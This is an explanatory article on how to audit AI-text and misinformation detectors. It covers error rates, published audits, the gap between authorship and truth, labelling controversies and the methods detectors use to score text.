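# Independent auditing of automated detectors for AI-generated misinformation

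## What these detectors do and what an outside audit is

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether an AI model wrote a piece of text. Teachers, editors, publishers and social media companies use these tools. Since the early research, one hope has been that detectors would catch machine-generated misinformation produced in bulk. In an outside audit, someone with no stake in the product collects texts whose authorship is certain, runs them through the detector and counts its mistakes.

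### What goes in and what comes out

To use a detector, a person only has to paste in text or upload a file. The tool then returns what the University of Kentucky's recommendations on detectors in education describe as a dashboard, with an overall summary and often a line-by-line breakdown. The summary is usually a percentage, but 60% can mean different things in different tools. Pangram, which is popular among journalists according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future*, returns the share of the text that it classes as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Other tools return the probability that the text came from an AI model.

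A writer at Oxford's Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, gave Pangram three snippets. Pangram labeled a ChatGPT answer about science facts as 100% AI-generated, with low confidence. After some hand editing, it labeled the same answer as moderately AI-assisted. It labeled the opening of one of the writer's own articles as 100% human, with high confidence.

A detector estimates who or what wrote a text, while a misinformation classifier estimates whether a text is false or not credible, whoever wrote it. Originality.ai, for instance, lists an AI checker and a fact checker as separate products on its *AI Detector* page.

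### Where people use them

Many readers paste an article into a detector when something in it feels off, and some then post the result to shame the writer, as the Reuters Institute describes. Substack, the newsletter platform, has partnered with Pangram to let readers run this check on its site, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Substack is adding an AI detection feature*.

Moderators and editors have a queue to sort. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received roughly 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. Clarke told NPR in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that he does not run detectors on manuscripts, though he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. According to the Reuters Institute, ProudlyHuman, which certifies work as human-made,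 combines the output of several detectors, refuses the certificate above a certain percentage and brings in a human reviewer when the case is less clear. A person can still overrule the software in a process like this.

Some detectors label posts automatically, without a person reviewing them. GPTZero's *AI Vision* is a browser extension that scans posts on Reddit, LinkedIn, X and other sites as the user scrolls, and puts a coloured badge on those it classes as AI-written. Cui (2026), writing for the company in *Scrolling through ghosts*, counted 43 million scanned posts and reported that the extension had flagged more than 18% of those scanned since mid-July. A platform can also use a detector's verdict to determine how many people see a post. In *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, Kitson (2026) reports LinkedIn's claim that views of what it identifies as "AI slop", meaning low-grade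 machine-made content, have fallen by 40%. LinkedIn's system relies partly on members' reports of AI spam, so it is not purely a detector, and the company does not disclose how those reports affect a post's reach.

### How to count the mistakes

In January 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a free detector and published two figures about it. On a test set of English texts the tool flagged 26% of the AI-written ones and, wrongly, 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). With 100 texts of each kind, those rates work out like this:

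| | Flagged as AI-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 9 (false positives) | 91 (true negatives) | 100 |
| AI-written | 26 (true positives) | 74 (false negatives) | 100 |
| All texts | 35 | 165 | 200 |

A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI-written text that it does not flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 9%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, here 26%.

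Precision is the share of flagged texts that came from an AI model. In the table's flagged column, that is 26 of 35, or about three in four. An editor looking at a flagged text wants this number because it gives the chance that the flag is right. But precision depends on the mix of AI and human texts, and the table splits them evenly only to keep the arithmetic easy.

Makers and journalists also quote accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In this example, it is 117 out of 200, or 58.5%. A detector that never flagged anything would score 50% on the same set.

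A detector bases its verdict on a score, and flags a text when the score is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human-written texts flagged by mistake but lets more AI text through. OpenAI wrote that it had set the threshold in the web version of its detector to keep false positives low, so the tool flagged a text only when its confidence score was very high. This probably helps explain why it missed three in four AI texts.

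Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on how the detector is used. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation quoted by NPR, warned in May 2026 that an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of a false positive, while a false negative can make readers lose trust in the whole trade. For somebody tracking a propaganda campaign, a false negative means that part of the campaign is still in circulation.

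### Who does the checking

OpenAI's two figures came from a first-party audit, in which the maker tests its own product. Makers know how the tool works and can test every version before release. They also choose the test texts and decide what to publish. OpenAI published its figures even though they were unflattering. The Reuters Institute notes that Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy. A figure like that means little to readers who do not know which texts were tested.

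In a second-party audit, the customer checks the product. Vanderbilt University paid for Turnitin, a plagiarism checker, and switched off its built-in AI detector in August 2023. Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt calculated that, at this rate, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. This was a limited audit because it relied on Turnitin's own figure for the false positive rate.

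A third-party audit is an examination by someone who does not make, buy or operate the tool and who can publish the result. Epoch AI, a research group, audited the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It gathered 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022 and so before ChatGPT. It then had three AI models write 297 passages from plain prompts such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and another 297 imitating the same writers' styles.

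Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. No detector missed more than two of the plainly prompted AI passages. The imitations were harder to detect. Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53.

### From GPT-2 to the tests of 2023

Researchers worried about machine-written news well before ChatGPT. In 2019 OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fluent English, and another group built Grover, which could write a news article to fit a headline, an author and a date. Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2020), in *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, surveyed the research that followed. They reported that people identified machine-generated fake news no better than chance, and that Grover had cost about $25,000 to build, which even an organisation with few resources could afford. As a remedy, they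 proposed detectors that platforms could use to automatically remove machine-generated text intended for abuse. In January 2023 OpenAI listed automated misinformation campaigns first among the problems its own detector might help with. By 20 July 2023 it had withdrawn the tool, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

That same spring, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, tested 14 detectors on the same 54 texts. Nine researchers supplied six texts each: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and machine-translated, two straight from ChatGPT, one from ChatGPT that they edited by hand, and one from ChatGPT that they ran through a paraphrasing tool. They kept their own writing off the internet and out of email attachments so that no model could have trained on it. Under the strictest scoring, which counted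 only clear and correct verdicts, the tools' accuracy ranged from 33% to 76%. The researchers summarized the results as all below 80% and only five above 70%, although Turnitin reached 81% under the most lenient of their three scoring methods. On the strict scoring, the tools correctly classified 94% of the English human texts, 69% of the translated ones, about two-thirds of the raw ChatGPT texts, 30% of the hand-edited ones and 15% of the paraphrased ones. Overall accuracy was a poor measure for this set because two-thirds of the texts came from ChatGPT, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 67%, higher than nine of the 14. With only nine texts of each kind, a single text changed a tool's result for that kind by 11 points. Two companies, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, had also provided logins and knew that the documents were part of a test, which the researchers gave as a reason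 for caution.

These figures are out of date, and the best commercial tools now do much better in outside tests. In 2023, GPTZero flagged all or part of three of the nine texts that the researchers had written in English; in Epoch AI's test, it flagged none of 495. The two sets of texts differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. NPR describes a June 2026 study in which researchers ran 160 academic papers through four detectors. Pangram, the most consistent of the four, correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 where a person had rewritten AI text. The University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, reports that all three commercial tools in a university evaluation kept false positives below 1%.

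### A verdict without an error rate

Higher average accuracy does little to help a person facing a single result. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who emailed back that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. She told NPR that she had written all of it herself. The client said the decision came down to experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. She now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look more human.

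The score that comes with a verdict describes the text and doesn't show how often the tool has been right. When the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book, one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage. Weber-Wulff and colleagues saw the same problem in universities, where the tools gave verdicts without evidence and a student accused by a teacher on that basis alone had no possible defence.

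According to *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), detector makers' accuracy claims are difficult to verify because they rest on proprietary data and methods. This is as true for an editor who pays for a detector as for a writer whose work it flags. On a platform that ranks posts automatically, writers may never learn that a detector assessed their work.

McGraw at least knew that detectors had flagged her writing. To find out how often those detectors flag text written entirely by people, she would have needed several hundred texts of known authorship and the same detector versions and settings her client had used.

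## Deciding what the detector is supposed to show

Before collecting texts, an auditor writes down the claim that the detector's verdict should support. "An AI wrote this", "this is false" and "this is deceptive" are separate claims, and each needs its own test. Testing for authorship requires texts whose origin is known for certain. Testing for falsity requires checking the texts' claims against outside sources. Deception depends on facts that may not appear in the text, such as who published it, what they knew and what they wanted readers to believe. For example, satire is often false without being deceptive, and a website posing as a local newspaper can deceive people with accurate stories.

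The claim also has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. "This tool catches AI misinformation" is too vague. A better version would be "At its default threshold, the June version of this tool flags English news articles of 300 words or more if a language model wrote them, and doesn't flag them if a person did." Even this leaves borderline cases. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of social media posts about disasters, counted a post as human-written if a language model had only corrected its spelling and grammar. Another auditor might call the same post AI-assisted. Either choice is defensible if the auditor makes it before seeing the results.

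Detector makers sometimes combine claims about authorship and intent. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool with a gauge that shows how likely a text is to be machine-generated. According to the paper, the classifier behind the gauge focuses solely on machine text "intended for malicious purposes", as distinct from machine translation or grammar correction. To test both claims, an auditor would need honest machine-translated news as well as machine-written propaganda, and would check whether the gauge stayed low for the honest texts.

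### Who wrote it and whether it is true

Emergency services sometimes use social media to find people who need help. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, residents posted rescue requests that included their addresses. Zhou and Zhan worry that a machine-written post about people trapped at a plausible address could send a boat to the wrong place. They also point out that people post false rumours and that AI systems can accurately restate official warnings. That gives four combinations, and a detector that never made a mistake would return these verdicts:

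| Author | Content | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | True | A flooded resident posts an address and asks for rescue | Human-written |
| Person | False | A neighbour spreads a rumour that a bridge has collapsed | Human-written |
| AI model | True | A chatbot restates an official evacuation warning | AI-written |
| AI model | False | A chatbot invents a family trapped at a real address | AI-written |

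The detector gives the same verdict on the rescue request as on the rumour, and the same verdict on the warning as on the invented family. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-written and 40 of those are false, while 80 of the 800 human posts are false. A moderator who used this detector to remove misinformation would flag 160 true posts along with the 40 false ones, and would miss the other 80 false posts. A more accurate detector would not help, because this one already identifies authorship without error.

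Real detectors perform worse on short posts. Zhou and Zhan took 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three more versions of each: one that a model had proofread, one that a model had written from the same facts, and a more emotional rewrite of the AI version. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5. Fourteen detector set-ups scored between 0.40 and 0.52 without retraining. One detector, OSM-Det, reached 0.82 after the researchers retrained its last stage on disaster posts. But the scores it gave posts then depended partly on tone, since they differed between the plain and emotional AI versions even though a model had written both.

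*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, found that changing only the formatting could reverse a detector's verdict. It concludes that a detector measures a text together with the conditions that produced it, including its source, layout and processing, and that a "machine text" verdict cannot justify an accusation. A detector sold as a test of authorship may therefore respond to something else that correlated with authorship in its training data.

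People also confuse authorship with truth. Many experiments ask participants only whether a text is real or fake, which leaves them no way to say that a machine wrote a true story. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, avoided this by giving participants one slider for human or machine and another for fake or legitimate. Across 2,318 judgments, participants rated human and machine writing almost the same on the authorship slider. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people judge human writing. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised the machine origin of 58.6% of false AI texts but only 44.6% of true ones, possibly because people who notice something false assume that a machine wrote it.

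### Why style doesn't reveal falsehood

Scholars had long used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to work out who wrote anonymous documents. Some researchers hoped it could also detect machine-generated lies, because people's style changes when they lie. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They used the detector from Grover, a 2019 news-writing model, and trained it further on examples for each test.

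In one test, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and the researchers added each answer to the end of its article. They discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false by hand. The detector then had to tell which articles ended with a false answer. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of this success came from length, because a single false statement made an answer count as false, so false answers tended to be longer. A classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

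In another test, the researchers started with *New York Times* articles. They deleted some instances of "not" or "no" and inserted the same number elsewhere, where the language model GPT-2 rated them plausible. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article, barely better than a coin toss, and 65% of the time with ten. These small edits are a realistic model of deception. Schuster and colleagues note that many of the "facts" in Wikipedia's longest-surviving known hoax article were slightly altered versions of true ones.

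The detector did much better at telling machine writing from human writing. After training on examples, it was right 94% of the time on whole articles by GPT-2, and 95% of the time when GPT-2 had added a single sentence to a human article. The fairest comparison uses the CNN articles, where accuracy was 83% when people wrote the true answers and Grover wrote the false ones, but 71% when Grover wrote both. Style helped the detector recognize machine-written text, but Grover's true and false sentences were similar in style.

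Outside sources helped more than a better eye for style. One volunteer judged about 100 of the CNN articles without looking anything up and scored 0.68 on F1, which combines precision with the share of cases caught and has a maximum of 1. Another volunteer, who could consult other sources, scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, this comparison is suggestive at best. In the *New York Times* test, some articles labeled false were not false. When the researchers checked the altered articles that people had taken for real, the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

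Grover and GPT-2 are very old models. A detector built on a 2026 model might recognise some false statements because it has learned the facts, but that would be fact-checking from memory, and an auditor should test it as such. Style also has limits as a way to detect misinformation written by people. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which stylistic features separated hyperpartisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but the F1 for fake news was only 0.46.

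### Software that looks for falsehood directly

The obvious tool for showing that content is false is a misinformation classifier, and researchers have built hundreds of them. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Xiao and Mayer, 2025) reviewed 248 well-cited papers on the subject and found that very few of the methods checked any facts. Every method for classifying whole articles relied on indirect signs such as emotional tone, genre or topic. About 70% of the papers that reported performance figures claimed more than 80% accuracy on at least one task.

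Much of the test data was old or narrow. About half of the papers on checking single claims used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact or from LIAR, a 2017 dataset of political statements taken from PolitiFact. Fewer than 10% of all the methods were tested on current data, and fewer than 5% on a live stream, although many of the papers cited the slowness of human fact-checking as the reason to automate it.

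The tests were often not independent of the training either. In 42% of the papers on whole articles, the classifier was trained and tested on articles about the same news story or stories, such as the 2016 US presidential election. A high score on such a test is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on future news. In the training data for one classifier of news websites, every reliable site was still online, but only 34% of the misinformation sites were. A classifier could do well on that data by learning to recognise sites that were offline.

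Xiao and Mayer also reran three of the methods. One was a 2021 neural network that had scored 99.5% on a set of 45,000 news articles. All the true articles in that set came from Reuters, so the network could have learned Reuters' house style. Xiao and Mayer gathered 100 new articles from Reuters and 100 from *The New York Times*, then edited half of each set to change names, reverse verbs and alter statistics while keeping the style. On these sets the network's accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Their review covers text in English and barely covers systems built on large language models, so its findings may not apply to newer fact-checkers that search for evidence. But it shows why an auditor should collect new test material instead of reusing the maker's.

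These classifiers can also be much worse at catching fake news written by people than fake news written by AI. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained ten classifiers on real news by people and fake news by both people and ChatGPT. The classifiers caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fake stories, but only 56% to 78% of human-written fakes in a set of celebrity stories and 30% to 68% in a set of political ones.

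But when Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real news articles, the classifiers accepted only 24% to 60% of them as real. The likely cause was that every AI-written article in the training data was fake, so the classifiers could use signs of AI writing to predict the "fake" label. When the researchers added ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories to the training data, the classifiers accepted 88% to 97% of such articles. Most of the classifiers also became better at catching human-written fakes.

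These figures come from ChatGPT's writing in 2023 and from small classifiers, so an auditor shouldn't apply them to a product sold in 2026, but the risk is still current. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats the finding, and *Truth over Tricks* (2025) treats it as part of a broader weakness. Misinformation classifiers can rely on sentiment, style, topic or how predictable the wording is. If the false stories in the training data are mostly negative and the true ones positive, a classifier can learn to detect negative sentiment instead of falsehood. *Truth over Tricks* tests for this by reversing the pairing, so that the false stories are positive and the true ones negative. Large language models used as judges also wrongly flag real entertainment news. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* considers style a plausible cause but says that earlier research had not established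 whether style alone was enough. Anyone auditing a misinformation classifier should therefore test true and false stories by both human and machine writers, especially true stories written by a machine.

### The photograph of Mount Fuji

A signal can be correct and still mislead people. In May 2024, Meta began labeling images "Made with AI" in response to concern about AI-generated deception. The photographer Peter Yan soon found the label on his own photograph of Mount Fuji. He had removed a trash bin from it with Generative Fill, an AI tool in Adobe's Photoshop. *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* describes Meta as "disclosing a true fact, but inviting a misleading inference". Yan had used AI to edit the picture, but most viewers took the label to mean that AI had generated it.

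The photography site PetaPixel tested Instagram's "Made with AI" label from outside. *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) reports that Instagram labelled a photo after staff used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from it. When they removed the speck with any of three older Photoshop tools, the image looked the same and got no label. The label also disappeared if they pasted the AI-edited image into a new file before uploading it. A follow-up, *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024), traced the difference to metadata, information stored in a file alongside the image. Generative Fill added metadata about the use of AI. Generative Remove, another Adobe tool built on the same kind of AI, did not, and Instagram did not label its images.

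Meta later changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both creation and editing, as Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* explains. Users could click on the label for details, but Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that in 29 days of October 2024, people on Instagram saw the label more than 1 trillion times and clicked on it or took some other action only about 60 million times. That is roughly six actions for every 100,000 views, so the short wording has to convey nearly everything users learn from the label.

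Labelling a text as AI-written can also change how much readers trust it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which trust fell when people learned that AI had been involved, and an older study in which readers preferred news articles with a human byline to identical articles credited to a computer. An "AI-written" badge may therefore make readers doubt a true report. An auditor can measure this effect by showing people the same article with and without the badge and asking how accurate they think it is. Substack says its own scan is for readers who expect a human writer, which is a claim about authorship, not truth.

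### When authorship is useful evidence

Knowing that a machine wrote an article can still help people who fight misinformation. A site that publishes dozens of machine-written articles a day under a name that sounds like a newspaper's deserves a closer look, even before anyone has checked a particular story. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, uses Pangram to find what it calls AI content farms. Pangram's software identifies sites where a substantial part of the content appears to be AI-generated, and NewsGuard's analysts then confirm the results and remove false positives.

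To count as a content farm, a site must also fail to disclose clearly that AI produces its content, and it must look to an average reader as if people wrote it. A text detector can't determine either, so human reviewers must judge both as well as check for Pangram's mistakes. NewsGuard had found 3,006 such sites by March 2026 and was adding 300 to 500 a month. It linked 358 of them to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that builds websites resembling local newspapers.

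AI-generated text is easier to detect across a whole site than in a single article. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, one false flag would be normal on a site with 100 such articles, but 60 would be very hard to explain by chance. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be if the articles share an unusual house style or come from the same translation service. An analyst who reads the site can look for either.

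In one of NewsGuard's examples of the harm, a content farm called News 24 claimed in October 2025 that Coca-Cola, which was not a Super Bowl sponsor, had threatened to cancel its sponsorship of the game if the rapper Bad Bunny performed. Advertisements from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies appeared alongside the story. But none of the three criteria requires a site to have published anything false. An advertiser who avoids every site on the list is avoiding undisclosed AI content. The link to false claims rests on NewsGuard's observation that such sites often originate them.

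NewsGuard sells this data and Pangram is its partner, so the project is not an outside audit of Pangram. An auditor would want to know how many of the flagged sites the analysts rejected, but the announcement does not include that number. The auditor would also need a sample of sites that Pangram did not flag, to estimate how many content farms it missed.

### Dismissing real evidence as AI-made

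Detectors can also help people discredit authentic material. When the public knows that fakes are easy to make, someone facing real, embarrassing evidence can claim it is fake. Researchers call the benefit to the liar the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants saw reports of real political scandals followed by the politician's false claim. The claim raised support for the politician and worked better than staying silent or apologising. It worked against written reports but largely failed against video, though Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) note some signs that politicians could also benefit in the video experiments when they accused opponents of smearing them. A detector's score might make such a denial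 more convincing, but these experiments did not test that.

In early 2026 pro-government influencers in Hungary claimed that AI had written the whole of a document outlining the opposition's election campaign, and posted screenshots from a detector called JustDone as evidence. AFP reported the case in *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam*, published in The Star. AFP's fact-checkers then gave JustDone a human-written report about the US-Iran war, and it returned "88% AI content" along with an offer to "humanise" the text for a fee. JustDone told AFP that no detector is 100% accurate and that its free version uses a lighter model.

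What mattered in Hungary was whether the document really came from the opposition, and even a reliable detector would not have answered that. Political parties also use AI to draft documents, so a machine-written document can be authentic. To find out where the document came from, a journalist would have to ask the party or trace how it became public.

AFP's investigation also suggests two checks to run before a full audit. The fact-checkers entered nonsense into JustDone and two similar tools, and all three flagged it as AI-written. JustDone and one of the others also appeared to work without an internet connection, so their results may have been scripted.

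## How a detector turns a text into a score

The method a detector uses to score a text largely determines which texts it will get wrong. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Others learn from examples of human and machine writing, have a model rewrite or judge the text, or search for a watermark that the model's developer put there. An auditor who knows the method can guess where the errors will be and collect texts that test for them.

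### How predictable the words are

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one, usually a likely one. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts this kind of detector to closed commercial models, the probabilities after "President" were 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald".

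A detector can use the same probabilities to score a text that already exists. It runs the text through a model and records the probability of each token that actually comes next. Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", count each word as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| Word | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

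Multiplying the five numbers gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.00001. Long texts always have tiny products, so detectors use an average per token. The usual average is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. The geometric mean here is the fifth root of 0.00001, or 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. On average, the next word was as hard to predict as a random pick from ten equally likely words. If the dog had chased a senator, and "senator" had a probability of 0.000002, the perplexity would be 100. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of perplexity, which is 2.3 for the first sentence and 4.6 for the second.

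Machine text tends to have low perplexity because the software that produced it kept picking likely tokens. People choose unlikely words more often. The simplest likelihood detector therefore flags any text with a perplexity below some threshold.

Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector does not have. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Because those two words rarely occur together, the answer had a higher perplexity than the average human text, and a perplexity detector may label such an answer human. It may also label a famous human text AI-generated. Pangram explains in *How does Pangram work?* that the Declaration of Independence appears thousands of times in the training data of language models, which makes every word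 of it easy to predict.

### Comparing the text with what the model would have written

Better likelihood methods allow for how predictable a text could have been in the first place. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, compare each token with the alternatives available at the same point in the text. Their score is

d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the text's log-likelihood, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. To get μ and σ, the detector keeps the original text fixed and draws a substitute for each token from the model's predictions at that position. It does this 10,000 times, or uses an exact formula that gives the same answer. μ is the mean of the substitutes' log-likelihoods, and σ is the standard deviation of those log-likelihoods.

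Suppose a text has a log-likelihood of −464, while the substitutes average −500 with a standard deviation of 12. Then d is 36/12, or 3. The text's words are more probable than the model's random picks usually are. In tests by Bao and colleagues, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0. An unusual subject lowers log p(x), but it also lowers μ, so it distorts d less than it distorts raw perplexity. The method's predecessor, DetectGPT, made about a hundred slightly altered copies of a text and scored each one separately. Fast-DetectGPT needs only one pass through the scoring model and ran 340 times faster.

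Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, uses two closely related models and divides one logarithm by another:

B = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

Falcon-7B-Instruct computes the ordinary perplexity of the text. For the cross-perplexity, a related model, Falcon-7B, makes its own predictions at every position, and the detector calculates how improbable Falcon-7B-Instruct finds them on average. The ratio of log-perplexity to log cross-perplexity therefore compares the words in the text with the words a similar model would have put there. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. Human text averages about 1, and the detector flags anything below 0.901. The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 but a ratio of only 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. A model's predictions would have been even less predictable than the actual words, so Binoculars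 correctly flagged the text.

Binoculars can still misclassify human-written documents that language models have memorised. It gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76 and flagged three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. They argue that this is consistent behaviour for a tool that estimates whether a language model could have produced a text, but it is still a false positive for anyone who wants to know who wrote the text. News articles often quote constitutions, prayers and old speeches, so an auditor should test some articles with long quotations.

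Detectors are also weakened by rarely having access to the model that wrote the text. They have to use a stand-in, which works only if models trained on similar human writing make similar predictions. Providers of closed models may also release only some of the token probabilities, and *Glimpse* estimates the rest. The Falcon models behind Binoculars date from 2023, so an auditor should check whether its threshold of 0.901 is still sensible for text from 2026 models.

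The code can also differ from the published formula. Zhou and Zhan, who ran Binoculars on disaster posts, note that the code averages cross-perplexity over a slightly different set of positions than perplexity. A few extra positions could matter on a short post, so an audit should record the exact code as well as the method's name.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Developers can train a classifier without a theory of how machines choose words. They show a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI", and adjust the network until its output, usually a number between 0 and 1, matches the labels.

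The training texts need to differ in authorship and as little else as possible, so some developers pair each human text with a machine-written version. For the detector it released in January 2023, OpenAI cut off Wikipedia and web articles partway, had 34 models finish them, and paired each result with the original (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023, *RADAR*).

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company pairs human documents with AI-generated ones. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common online. For a human document, a language model writes a "synthetic mirror", a text on the same topic and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives examples of the prompts. For a review, the prompt asks for a new review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same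 number of words. For a student essay, one prompt asks for a good title and another asks for an essay with that title.

Writing tens of millions of mirrors would have been too expensive, and most would have added little to the training, because the network quickly learned to classify the easy cases. Emi and Spero trained a first version on a smaller set and ran it on the large pool of human documents. They collected the human texts it wrongly flagged, had language models write mirrors of them, added both to the training set and trained again. This procedure, called hard negative mining, focuses training on human writing that resembles AI writing. It probably accounts for much of Pangram's low false positive rate, though it can only correct errors on kinds of writing in the pool.

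It's hard to know exactly what such a network has learned. Pangram examined the internal representations of version 3.3.2 and found that AI texts clustered by the family of models that wrote them, even though the training labels didn't include the family. Some cues are simple enough to count by hand. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. A classifier can use thousands of such cues at once, but its score comes without reasons that a writer could dispute.

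### Training against a paraphraser

People who want to avoid detection often run AI text through a paraphrasing tool. Hu and colleagues built RADAR to prepare a detector for this by training it against an opponent. They took 160,000 human documents from the web and had a language model continue the first 30 tokens of each. They then trained two more models in turn:

1. The paraphraser rewrites the AI texts. Its reward is the probability, according to the detector, that a person wrote the result, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the paraphraser to earn more reward.
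2. The detector trains on the human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases. Because there are two AI texts for every human one, the training formula gives each AI text less weight.

The two steps repeat until the detector stops improving on a separate set of texts. The detector trains on harder paraphrases in each round, much as Pangram's classifier trains on harder human texts. Because it has trained against only one paraphraser, an auditor should also test it on texts from other paraphrasers and texts that people have edited by hand.

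### Estimating how much an AI changed

A yes-or-no verdict suits texts that come entirely from a person or entirely from a machine, but many texts are a mix. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked the chatbot to change the user's own text. Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, distinguish two kinds of mixed text. When a person writes one paragraph and an AI writes the next, each sentence has one author, but when an AI paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence has two. EditLens, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is for the second kind.

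They had language models edit human texts using 303 different instructions, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They then measured how much each edited text differed from its original in two ways. Cosine distance compares numerical summaries of the two texts' meaning, and soft n-grams measures the share of phrases in the edited text that closely match a phrase in the original. They trained a network to predict each measure from the edited text alone, because a detector normally doesn't have the original.

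The score is therefore an informed guess about how much AI editing changed a draft that the detector has never seen. If one writer produced a sentence unaided and another arrived at the same sentence after heavy AI editing, EditLens would have to give both the same score. At best, it can predict the average amount of editing behind similar texts. A person whose natural style resembles AI-edited prose may get a middling score without having used AI.

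The measures are also imperfect stand-ins for AI involvement. Soft n-grams checks only whether the remaining phrases match the original, so it would register no change if an AI deleted half of an article. Thai and colleagues asked three people very familiar with AI writing to compare pairs of edited texts and say which was more heavily edited. Their agreement with the two measures was 0.67 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is decent support for using the measures in training, but the people disagreed with them fairly often.

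A single score also doesn't show how the edits were spread across a text. *MixDetect* (2026), a later method that scores individual words, measures the share of a text that an AI edited and the intensity of the edits separately, then multiplies them. A text with one-fifth of its words completely rewritten and a text lightly polished throughout could both score 0.2. The difference matters to a news editor because the rewritten fifth might contain all the facts.

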